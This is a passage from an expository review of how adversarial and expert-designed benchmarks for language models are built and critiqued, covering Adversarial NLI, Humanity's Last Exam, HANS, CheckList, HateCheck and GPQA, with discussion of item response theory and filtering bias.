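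Crowdworkers assisted by a program found the cheapest errors in the ELECTRA model. In this version of the experiment, the program had been trained on questions from *Beat the AI*, and it suggested an answer from the passage as well as a question. Workers needed about 11 minutes per confirmed error, or less than $3 of their time. A good assistant therefore helped untrained writers at least as much as linguistic training seems to have helped the experts, though researchers had to build and train it first.

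Teamwork is harder to judge. The Texas team had the impression that larger groups wrote better questions. In the smaller team, pairs did slightly better than people working alone, and all three together did worst, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The linguists often disagreed about which questions would fool the model, which may explain why discussing them took so long. Two people need to be twice as successful as one to justify the extra time, and neither team came close to showing that they were.

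Practice seems to have mattered more. The linguists already had postgraduate degrees in the subject, but when they worked alone, their success rate was zero in the first session. It rose to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. These sessions were short, and the writers may also have become better at choosing passages. Even so, much of their skill came from knowledge of one particular model, which a crowdworker with enough paid time could also acquire.

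### Quiz writers and the model's evidence

The contest ruled out questions that depend on specialist knowledge. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) instead relied on such knowledge. Its question writers were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, a competition in which a moderator reads out a series of clues about one answer, starting with the hardest, and players can interrupt as soon as they recognise the answer. The writers drafted questions on a website that showed the computer's guesses and the words in the draft that led to them.

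This shows a writer what to change. For example, a question about Marie Curie that mentions polonium would let a search program find the answer easily. A writer who sees the word highlighted can instead refer to an element named after a country that did not exist as a state at the time. Players who know the story can still work out the answer, but the program no longer has a rare word to search for.

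People and computers then played live matches on the finished questions. The questions seemed normal to the human players, but both search programs and neural networks failed on them. Computers had been winning on ordinary questions, so this result shows that the writers had not simply made everything more obscure.

The writers in this project needed both strategy and knowledge. The website supplied much of the strategy by showing which words helped the computer. To replace those words, the writers had to know several other facts about the subject and judge which of them a good player would recognise. A crowdworker could have used the same website, but would often have had to look up a substitute clue without knowing how familiar it was to players. The project had no comparison group of crowdworkers, so it did not test this.

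Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed a milder version of the same effect. They fooled the model with 4 of their 4 questions on science and 5 of 7 on literature, but only 8 of 23 on sport. They attribute this partly to their own interests and partly to the style of the sport passages, which were full of figures. They suggest giving technical passages to specialists and general ones to crowdworkers. With so few questions per subject, this is only a reasonable guess.

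### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, leading models were scoring above 90% on once-difficult general-knowledge tests, and an educated person without special training could hardly write a factual question that they would get wrong. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) therefore drew on specialists for *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, contains 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. About 41% of the questions are on mathematics. One of the others is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

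The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in total. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The prizes average $200 per public question, not counting the reviewers' time, compared with about $1 per item in Adversarial NLI. Crowdworkers usually earned a bonus for beating the model. Here, every accepted question had already done that, and the organisers awarded the prizes for quality, so writers had nothing extra to gain from a question that was merely confusing.

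Questions went through several stages:

1. The writer submitted a question with a short answer, a full solution and their name and institution.
2. Several leading models tried it. It went forward if they all failed or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing.
3. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored the question and helped the writer to improve it.
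4. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the questions that had done well.
5. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report mistakes.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. Reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates. The organisers chose the 2,500 public questions from these candidates, along with a private set for detecting models that had memorised the public questions.

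The first step amounts to a raw error rate of about 19%, almost the same as in Adversarial NLI. The similarity is a coincidence, but it gives an idea of how much the models had improved. In 2019, crowdworkers using short texts and ordinary English defeated one model with about one draft in five. Five years later, specialists who could ask about anything in their field succeeded about as often, though their questions had to defeat several models at once.

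The best models tested around the time of the launch scored between 3% and 9%, partly because the organisers had removed the questions that such models could answer. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, but that figure dates from 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed.

The specialists mainly contributed knowledge. The question about the hummingbird's tendons mostly tests whether a model knows about them, not how well it reasons. Many of the mathematics questions require long chains of reasoning, but writing them still took advanced training. Unlike the Texas linguists, the contributors did not have to understand how the models worked. They only had to find something the models could not do, and the check in the second step showed them whether they had succeeded.

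Specialist knowledge also makes the answers hard to verify. Any careful reader can check a question about a short passage, and Nangia and colleagues could ask ten people about each of their questions. Only a few people in the world may be able to check the hummingbird question without research. Requiring the models to fail adds to the problem, because a model that answers correctly will seem to have failed if the official answer is wrong.

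In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, compared the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research and estimated that about 29% conflicted with it. The benchmark's organisers then had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. Some of these cases are probably open scientific disputes rather than mistakes. But even the lower estimate means that a model with perfect knowledge might score only about 82% on those subjects. This hardly mattered when the best models scored 25%, but it matters much more for models close to that limit, because further gains might only mean that a model has learnt to repeat the official mistakes.

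## Expert-designed test suites: items written from a theory of failure

The contest teams and the contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to write items that particular models got wrong. Four test suites for language tasks from 2019 and 2020 were instead based, in different ways, on a theory of what a model should be able to do or how it was likely to fail.

### Templates aimed at a shortcut

HANS is the set by McCoy and colleagues that contains the sentences about the doctors and the lawyer. It targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one above it:

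| Shortcut | The model assumes that a sentence entails... | Item on which this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of it | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

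Each shortcut has ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and a program filled in each template 1,000 times. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model could not reject "The doctor paid the actor" just for being implausible.

On items where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the four models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%. BERT did a little better on some templates, but it failed every item in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Other tests suggested that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the shortage of counterexamples in the training data.

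They tested this explanation by adding 30,000 items of the same kind to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Every model then did very well on HANS, except one that ignores word order. But when the team left some templates out of the added data, BERT did not always generalise to them. It got 0% on passive sentences that entail their active version, probably because none of the added passives did, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them in place of the old one.

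The items are also hard for untrained readers. Three linguists who had never seen HANS scored 97%, but 95 Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for similar workers on MultiNLI. The workers made about as many mistakes where the shortcuts worked as where they failed, so they were not following the shortcuts. Reaching some of the official answers may require a linguist's care.

Small models still fail on HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT got only 10%, 1% and 5% of the items right where the three shortcuts, respectively, give the wrong answer. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports initial scores of 39% for a LLaMA model and 45% for a Qwen model, both trained on a small part of MultiNLI, and its method raises these scores by only five to eight points.

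Nobody seems to have published HANS scores for the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4 scores of 100%, 74% and 80% on the three groups. The paper's results also show why HANS needs both misleading and straightforward items. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 96% of the misleading lexical-overlap items right but only 54% of the straightforward ones, so its high score on the misleading items came from a bias towards answering "no" rather than from more careful reading.

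### Small edits that change the answer

Templates give an expert control but produce stiff sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to existing benchmark items, usually so that the right answer changed too. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, the "with" phrase modifies "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but it modifies "demanded" in the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency". A model that always attaches "with" to the same word gets only one of the two right.

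The editors were researchers who knew the benchmarks well and in most cases had built them. They covered ten benchmarks, including these five. A model passes a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

| Task | Score on originals | Score on edited items | Sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
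| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

If both scores in the last row refer to the same 150 sentences, the program got exactly one of the two versions right about 76% of the time. We would expect this if it hardly ever took the end of the phrase into account. The same program scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark of sentence structure, which had not exposed the problem.

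The pass rates are harder to interpret because a larger set gives a model more chances to fail. The photo sets contain about three items each. A model with the same accuracy, whose mistakes were unrelated to one another, would pass roughly 28% of these sets, so the actual pass rate of 30% adds little information beyond the two scores.

The edited items were not much harder for people. Researchers who had not written the edits tried four of the ten benchmarks and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals, while the models scored 4.6 to 15.2 points lower. But these researchers were experts, and the HANS results suggest that crowdworkers might have struggled more.

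Gardner and colleagues advise against using crowdworkers to write the edits, because it is hard to explain to them which phenomena a benchmark should cover. They also advise against using a model in the loop, because it would bias the edits towards that model's quirks. They tested neither claim. No one seems to have rerun the ten sets on models from 2025 or 2026.

### A grid of capabilities

Contrast sets rely on people who know a particular benchmark well. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from software testing, is an attempt to put that kind of knowledge into a general procedure. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events and tolerance of typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

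- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple items with known answers. For example, "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative.
- An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant, such as the city in a message to an airline, and checks that the model's answer stays the same.
- A *directional test* makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" should not make a message more positive.

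The last two types need no answer key, so a tester can apply them to any text. For the first type, the tester writes templates, and a language model suggests words to fill the gaps.

The commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 90% and 100% of the items like the one about the plane. BERT failed 85% of them, although it had correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with negation in an ordinary benchmark. Google's service rated 35% of messages as clearly more positive after a negative phrase was added.

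Newer models do much better on tests in this style but still make mistakes. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the sentiment tests, depending on the capability, with no examples to learn from, and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 74% to 90%. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 36 expected relations between a model's answers and found an average failure rate of 18%, with GPT-4 lowest at 14%. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested in both papers.

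### How much expertise a method can replace

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for the company's sentiment service. The team had already tested the service extensively. In about five hours, it came up with roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20 of them. The team found many errors it had not known about. It also proposed tests for things the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints like "I wish it was good".

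The second study had 18 participants, 8 from industry and 10 from universities. They had two hours, including instructions, to find faults in a BERT model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six people got no further help, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list and the template tool.

| Average per person | No help | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
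| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list more than doubled the number of faults found, while the template tool added less than one fault per person, well within the variation between participants. Participants rated the seriousness of their own findings, but a second person's ratings gave almost the same totals.

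A written method can therefore replace some expertise. Only one of the 18 participants had worked on this task before, but they found a fault worth investigating about every 20 minutes with the list and every 55 minutes without it. However, all of them had taken a graduate course in language processing or had equivalent experience. They already knew how negation or coreference (two expressions referring to the same thing) might affect a model, and used the list mainly as a reminder to test for it. Crowdworkers might need much more explanation. The study included no crowdworkers, so it is not evidence that CheckList can turn them into experts.

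### Expertise from outside research

For *HateCheck*, a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Most had no technical background, but they had seen what moderation systems get wrong, and most had been targets of hate. Several complained that the systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

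The interviews and earlier research yielded 59 candidate tests, which the team cut to 29. Eighteen cover kinds of hateful message, and eleven cover harmless messages that resemble them. One harmless item reads, "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting". Two BERT classifiers correctly labelled only 29% and 30% of messages of this kind, and Google Jigsaw's Perspective only 18%. A fourth system, SiftNinja, scored 79%, but only because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it detected just 9% of the hateful messages.

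The team checked its answers against those of ten trained annotators, who were paid £16 an hour. Five annotators labelled each item, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.93. At least four of the five agreed with the team on all but 22 of the 3,901 items. The team removed those 22 and every other item made from the same templates, 173 in total, since a mistake in a template can affect every item made from it.

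To achieve this clarity, Röttger and colleagues left out humour, because their sources disagreed about when a joke is hateful. They also left out anything that depends on a conversation. Crowdworkers in the campaign by Dinan and colleagues, however, had found it easy to get past a filter by using conversation.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages. It kept most of the tests but dropped those for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents for them.

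### Questions that outsiders cannot look up

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in November 2023, is based on a theory about people rather than models. Specialists wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside the field who could search the web. A good question should be answerable for the specialists and very hard for the outsiders.

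According to LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, the specialists scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards. The outsiders scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. But even with those mistakes excluded, the specialists disagreed with the official answer about a quarter of the time, and in each case either the specialist or the official answer was wrong.

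Models are usually tested on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which LabIndex reports a specialist score of 81.3%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* applies the figures of 65% and 34% to this subset, and OpenAI uses an expert baseline of 70%. The confusion matters because the best models lead specialists by 14 points on one figure and 30 on another.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, or nine wrong answers, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid. If so, the remaining wrong answers may result more from flawed questions than from model failures.

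### How the two kinds of test have aged

Hate speech offers an unusually direct comparison between theory-led and model-led writing. HateCheck and the adversarial set by Vidgen and colleagues both date from 2020, and Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, ran two current OpenAI models on both. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to hateful and harmless messages and has a maximum of 100:

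| | HateCheck | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.4 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.6 | 89.7 |

The adversarial set has stayed harder. Some of the difference probably comes from disputed answers, which were more common in its later rounds. Its writers also tried to make every item difficult, while HateCheck deliberately includes easy ones.

Adversarial NLI has aged in a similar way. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-4o and 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is barely above the 56.1% for a RoBERTa trained by Nie and colleagues. GPT-4 had scored higher on HANS two years earlier, though HANS has two possible answers rather than three.

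Expert suites lose their difficulty sooner but can stay useful for diagnosis. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) breaks down HateCheck errors for three open models. Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the messages that quote hate in order to condemn it but only 5% of the hateful messages that contain slurs, a difference that an average over all items would hide. The model was evidently still reacting more to words than to the writer's purpose in using them, the same fault that Röttger and colleagues had found in 2020.

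### Cost, volume and naturalness

Expert-written items need not be expensive. Most contrast-set edits took one to three minutes. At the $40 an hour that Parrish and colleagues assumed for linguists, that is about 67 cents to $2 per item, compared with about $1 for an item in Adversarial NLI. The photo model got 39% of the edited items wrong, so an editor working at that speed would have produced a model error every three to eight minutes. Crowdworkers in round 2 of Adversarial NLI needed about 11.5 minutes to produce a confirmed error. This comparison favors the experts, who started from finished items and faced a weaker model. Some edits were also slower, with changes to sentence structure taking 15 minutes each.

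Templates take even less effort per item, but the number of items they produce is misleading. HANS has 30,000 items made from only 30 templates. When BERT fails all 1,000 items from one template, those failures are close to a single finding. Extra items help mainly when the words that change affect the model's accuracy. In HateCheck, one BERT classifier correctly classified about 35% of the template items that mentioned women and about 70% of the same items when they mentioned other groups.

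Neither approach guarantees natural language. People are unlikely to write "The senator near the lawyer danced" outside a linguistics paper, and writers trying to beat a model also produce contorted questions. Contrast sets come closest to ordinary benchmark items because they start from such items. HateCheck's messages are short, but annotators flagged only 23 of them as unrealistic, each by a single annotator.

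### Failures that nobody expected

The main objection to theory-led tests is that experts find only the failures they expect. Gardner and colleagues concede that even experts' intuition won't reveal every gap in a benchmark. Both they and Röttger and colleagues warn that passing such a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. In the CheckList study, the participants who had the list reinvented, between them, almost all of the researchers' own simple tests. This suggests that the method is reliable, but also that a shared list leads people to write the same tests.

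Sugawara and Tsugita point out that test designers are free to choose the skill, the items and the measure of success, and that in psychology this kind of freedom is known to produce false findings. An expert who chose a weakness after watching a model fail could make almost any model look bad. They recommend that designers state in advance what a test is for and justify each step from the items to the conclusion.

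Defenders of theory-led tests can reply that an unexpected failure is of limited use if nobody can explain it. Even the linguist's tags for Adversarial NLI do not show why the model went wrong. McCoy and colleagues had an explanation before they began and could test it by changing the training data. The reply is strong when the aim is to repair a model, but weaker when the aim is to find out whether a system is safe to release, because a failure matters to that decision even if nobody can explain it.

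The two approaches also overlap more than the objection suggests. Paschalides and colleagues trained a small classifier on the adversarial hate-speech set and tested it on HateCheck, where it scored 84.5. It scored only 27.3 and 33.4 when trained on two collections of ordinary social-media posts. People trying to fool a classifier had apparently covered much of what the experts chose to test. But the collections also define hate differently, and HateCheck and the adversarial set are not fully independent, because Bertie Vidgen worked on both.

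Experts cannot plan for changes in language after a suite is finished, such as new slurs and new ways of disguising them. Röttger and colleagues themselves suggest continuing to collect adversarial examples to keep up.

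## Re-analyses of finished test sets: difficulty, fairness and disputed answers

A model may do badly on a finished test set because the items are hard, because they are especially suited to exposing that model's weaknesses, or because some of the official answers are wrong. Since the score alone can't separate these causes, several teams have tried to do so by comparing many models' and people's answers to existing test sets.

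### Difficulty and discrimination

The share of test-takers who miss an item is a crude measure of its difficulty. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) compare the questions "What is a capital of Georgia?" and "Who founded Tbilisi?" The same number of people might miss each question. But people who know more do better on the second. Knowledge hardly helps on the first, because the right answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi.

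Item response theory makes use of this difference. From a table of everyone's right and wrong answers, it estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- β (beta) is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.
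- α (alpha) is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

The scale is usually centred on 0, with most test-takers between −2 and 2. An item might have a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. A weak model with an ability of 0 then has a chance of answering correctly of 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.5), or 18%. A strong model with an ability of 2 has a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. If the item had the same difficulty but a discrimination of only 0.3, the chances would be 43% and 57%, and the answers would be weak evidence of which model is better. The question about Georgia's capital would behave like this low-discrimination item.

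Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied a version of this method to 29 English test sets. They added a third parameter for lucky guesses. If a third of blind guesses are right, this raises the weak model's chance of answering correctly in the first example from 18% to 45%. They used 18 models, each at five stages of training, so each item had 90 answers.

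To find out which sets could still measure progress, they calculated the slope of each item's curve at the ability of their best model, a large version of ALBERT. In the two-parameter version, this slope is α × p × (1 − p). For the item above, it is 0.22 at an ability of 2 but only 0.02 at an ability of 4, where a model is already right 99% of the time and can barely improve.

By this measure, SNLI and MultiNLI had little room left to measure further improvement in models. Most items in Adversarial NLI were relatively difficult, but they discriminated only moderately well between models. Vania and colleagues found that sets with many hard items did not always separate strong models from weak ones. On the 22 sets with human scores, the gap between human and model scores correlated only weakly with the slope measure (0.21).

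A test set whose items were selected against a model can still separate models well. HellaSwag, whose makers used models to filter out easy items, was among the three best sets. WinoGrande, which was filtered similarly, was hard for all the models but had low discrimination.

Adversarial NLI's items may look harder in these estimates than they would with an unrelated group of models, because 14 of the 18 models were versions of RoBERTa, which crowdworkers had attacked in two of the three rounds. The difficulty estimates also do not explain why an item is hard. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the 20 hardest items all had the answer "false" and 19 of the 20 easiest had the answer "true". The models may simply have favoured "true" because it is the more common answer in that set.

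### Keeping one model's failures

Suppose that models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 ordinary items, and a team builds a test from the 200 that A failed. A now scores 0% by construction. B's score depends entirely on how many of its failures coincide with A's:

| Failures that B shares with A | B's score on all 1,000 items | B's score on the 200 kept items |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (errors are independent) | 80% | 80% |
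| 100 (half are shared) | 80% | 50% |
| 200 (all are shared) | 80% | 0% |

If the errors are independent, B fails a fifth of the items in any group, so the kept items are no harder for B than the discarded ones.

The same selection can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose model C fails 300 of the original items, independently of A, and so scores 70% on the kept items. Model D, which is closely related to A, fails only 150 of the original items, but 120 of those are among A's failures, so it scores 40% on the kept items. D is then 30 points worse than C on the selected set, although it was 15 points better on the full set. This happens even if every item is clear and correctly labelled.

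Bowman and Dahl worry that a new model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the model the test's builders selected against, or merely by making different ones, which the set misses because it lacks the items that would expose them. This rewards models that are "different without being better". Developers could exploit that, for example by avoiding all the text on which the earlier model was trained.

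It therefore matters how many errors real models share. Williams and colleagues compared the predictions of several models on the Adversarial NLI development items. The predictions of the RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.70. If both models used the three labels equally often, they gave the same label to about 80% of the items. Crowdworkers had selected these items against the same models, so the overlap on ordinary items could differ.

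### The reversal in Adversarial NLI

The published results for Adversarial NLI contain this kind of reversal. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on various combinations of data and then tested them. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives about 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) | Ordinary MultiNLI |
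|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT: the same plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa: the same plus round 1 and FEVER | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |

The last row describes RoBERTa, the kind of model that crowdworkers attacked in round 2. It leads BERT by almost five points on MultiNLI but trails it by 13 points on round 2. BERT's 32.6% is no better than guessing. RoBERTa scores below chance because the set consists of items that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly.

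Of the two models in the bottom rows, only RoBERTa was also trained on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia. The top two rows remove that difference, and RoBERTa still scores lower on both later rounds. The 3.5-point gap in round 2 could be due to chance, but the 6.7-point gap in round 3 is too large to be.

RoBERTa's handicap remained after more training. When both models had trained on every data set, including all three rounds, RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on round 1 but by less than one point on round 2 (48.9% to 48.3%). A third model, XLNet, scored 50.7% on round 2, although it was slightly behind RoBERTa on MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues concluded that the crowdworkers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa in general, which more examples alone could not fix.

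One of the two precautions Nie and colleagues took was to use several copies of the model in rounds 2 and 3. But all the copies were RoBERTa, so this could not protect the set from a bias against the whole RoBERTa family. They note that later teams could use a mix of different models instead.

The other precaution was to reserve some writers for the test set, so that a model could not gain by learning their habits in training. Nie and colleagues call the effect negligible, but the fully trained models scored three to five points lower on the reserved writers' items than on the whole test set. Models without any Adversarial NLI training scored about the same on both, so the trained models had probably picked up some of the other writers' habits. Reserving writers does not correct for the selection of items against RoBERTa.

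### Filtering with 18 models

A comparison of two or three models can't establish how general the problem is. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a larger experiment with a program in place of the human writers. They took four existing test sets (SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA) and filtered each of them against 18 models in turn. The filtering worked as follows:

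1. They trained the model on a small part of the training data and used it to convert each item into a list of numbers.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random part of the training data.
3. They removed every test item that more than a set share of the classifiers got right.
4. They repeated the second and third steps until few items dropped out.

The researchers then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on what was left, and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs. Because they used every model both as a filter and as a model to be tested, they could see how the choice of filter affected the ranking.

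Filtering made the tests harder, and stronger filters made them harder still. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa.

But the order of the models changed from one filter to the next. On the two inference sets, all the models scored between 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, so a few items decided which model came first. The multiple-choice sets kept more of the original order, and stronger models still tended to do better. Phang and colleagues concede that some disorder is expected, because models that are close to guessing will finish in a nearly random order under any filter.

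When models were tested on a set that had been filtered with the same pretrained model, they fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall. No model gained a place, and randomness cannot explain this pattern. The tested copy had been trained separately from the copy used for filtering, so the handicap had carried over from one copy to another, as it did with RoBERTa.

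The filters also tended to keep disputed items. Five crowdworkers had labelled each inference item, and an item needed three matching labels to enter the original sets. The stronger the filter, the lower the agreement on the items that remained. Items removed in the first pass had high agreement whichever model did the filtering.

When a test set keeps only the items a model fails, a stronger model can leave a higher share of disputed items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are disputed and every model disagrees with the official answer on half of them. A weak model that also fails 200 clear items leaves a set of 250, of which 20% are disputed. A strong model that also fails only 30 clear items leaves a set of 80, of which 63% are disputed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the low-agreement items were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Scoring a model as right or wrong on them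 makes sense only if they were merely difficult.

It is less certain how much of this applies to items that people write. A filter can only choose from existing items, whereas a crowdworker who fails to fool the model can think of something new that would be hard for any model. Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI and on the questions from *Beat the AI*. Both sets were harder for all the models, and RoBERTa was again well below chance on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. But the 18 models included only two that crowdworkers had attacked, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about items that people write. They advise others to test many models and not to judge a set's difficulty by the score of the model it was built against.

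### Can an adversarial set serve as a fixed benchmark?

Bowman, who co-wrote both critiques, went further in the keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)*. According to the abstract, it is "essentially impossible" to build a usable fixed benchmark in this way for comparing future models. Phang and colleagues wrote that their findings do not rule the method out.

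Bowman and Dahl argue that when one model clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the whole task. They object that an adversarial set may not provide this evidence, because a later model could lose a skill that an earlier model had mastered and still get the same score.

Bowman and Dahl prefer to have crowdworkers write most of the items and experts fill gaps and repair faults afterwards. They do not want experts to write the benchmarks, because researchers tend to write about the phenomena their field already studies and would gain detailed control over the tests of their own systems.

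Their alternative is expensive, which is the best argument for keeping hard items. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, and so does raising it from 98% to 98.1%. A test of a few thousand items can detect the first improvement, but detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 new items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. A difficult set can be much smaller if its labels are reliable.

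Defenders of adversarial items can also argue that an unusual question is still a legitimate one. Nie and colleagues accepted an item for their test set only if other people confirmed its label, so the items require nothing that people can't do. *longhorns at DADC 2022*, written by linguists, makes a similar argument about its garden-path questions. These are hard to follow on first reading, but the team expects that people could work them out with enough time, though it did not test this on any readers. A model that is said to understand English should arguably cope with such questions, however rare they are.

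This reply is right about single questions. If a competent reader can answer a question from the passage and a model can't, the model has a fault. But the objection is about the whole set, and a set of fair questions can still make an unfair comparison if one of the models being compared was used to select them.

Two changes would reduce the unfairness. Teams could require several unrelated models to fail each question, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. This spreads the disadvantage over more models, though it still favours any model outside the panel. Bowman and Dahl suggest contests in which people write against each of several models and the organisers compare how hard it was to find valid failures. Every model is then tested on questions aimed at its own weaknesses. But the organisers have to recruit writers again for each new model, whereas a fixed set costs almost nothing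 to reuse.

The handicap should also matter less over time. RoBERTa is no longer competitive, and a test set that was unfair to it in 2020 may still allow a fair comparison of two current models if neither shares RoBERTa's particular errors. Wrong and disputed answers remain a problem because they count against any model that reads the text correctly.

### What the items ask

Whether adversarial writing skews a test towards certain skills depends on what the items contain. For Adversarial NLI, the linguist's tags in the study by Williams and colleagues describe the items' content. An item can have several tags, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

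| Share of items that involve... | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences (negation, comparison, cause, word meaning) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Grammar, implied meaning or wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside knowledge or plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
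| A label that the linguist rejected | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The fall in the first row seems to come from training each new model on the previous rounds, which should have made the models better with numbers and led the writers to try something else. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the small drop in round 2.

Their breakdown by source points to another explanation for the much larger drop in round 3. Across all Wikipedia items, 39.7% involved numbers, compared with 3.5% of items based on fiction and 10.5% of those based on how-to guides. Since rounds 1 and 2 used only Wikipedia, the share among the Wikipedia items in round 3 must also have been about 40%. Writers therefore relied on numbers as much as before when working from the same kind of passage, and the overall share fell because the team had added passages with fewer numbers.

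The model in the loop's influence on the content is harder to judge, because Williams and colleagues did not tag a comparable set written without a model. The clearest evidence that it skews the content is still the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, in which workers trying to beat a model asked fewer "when" questions.

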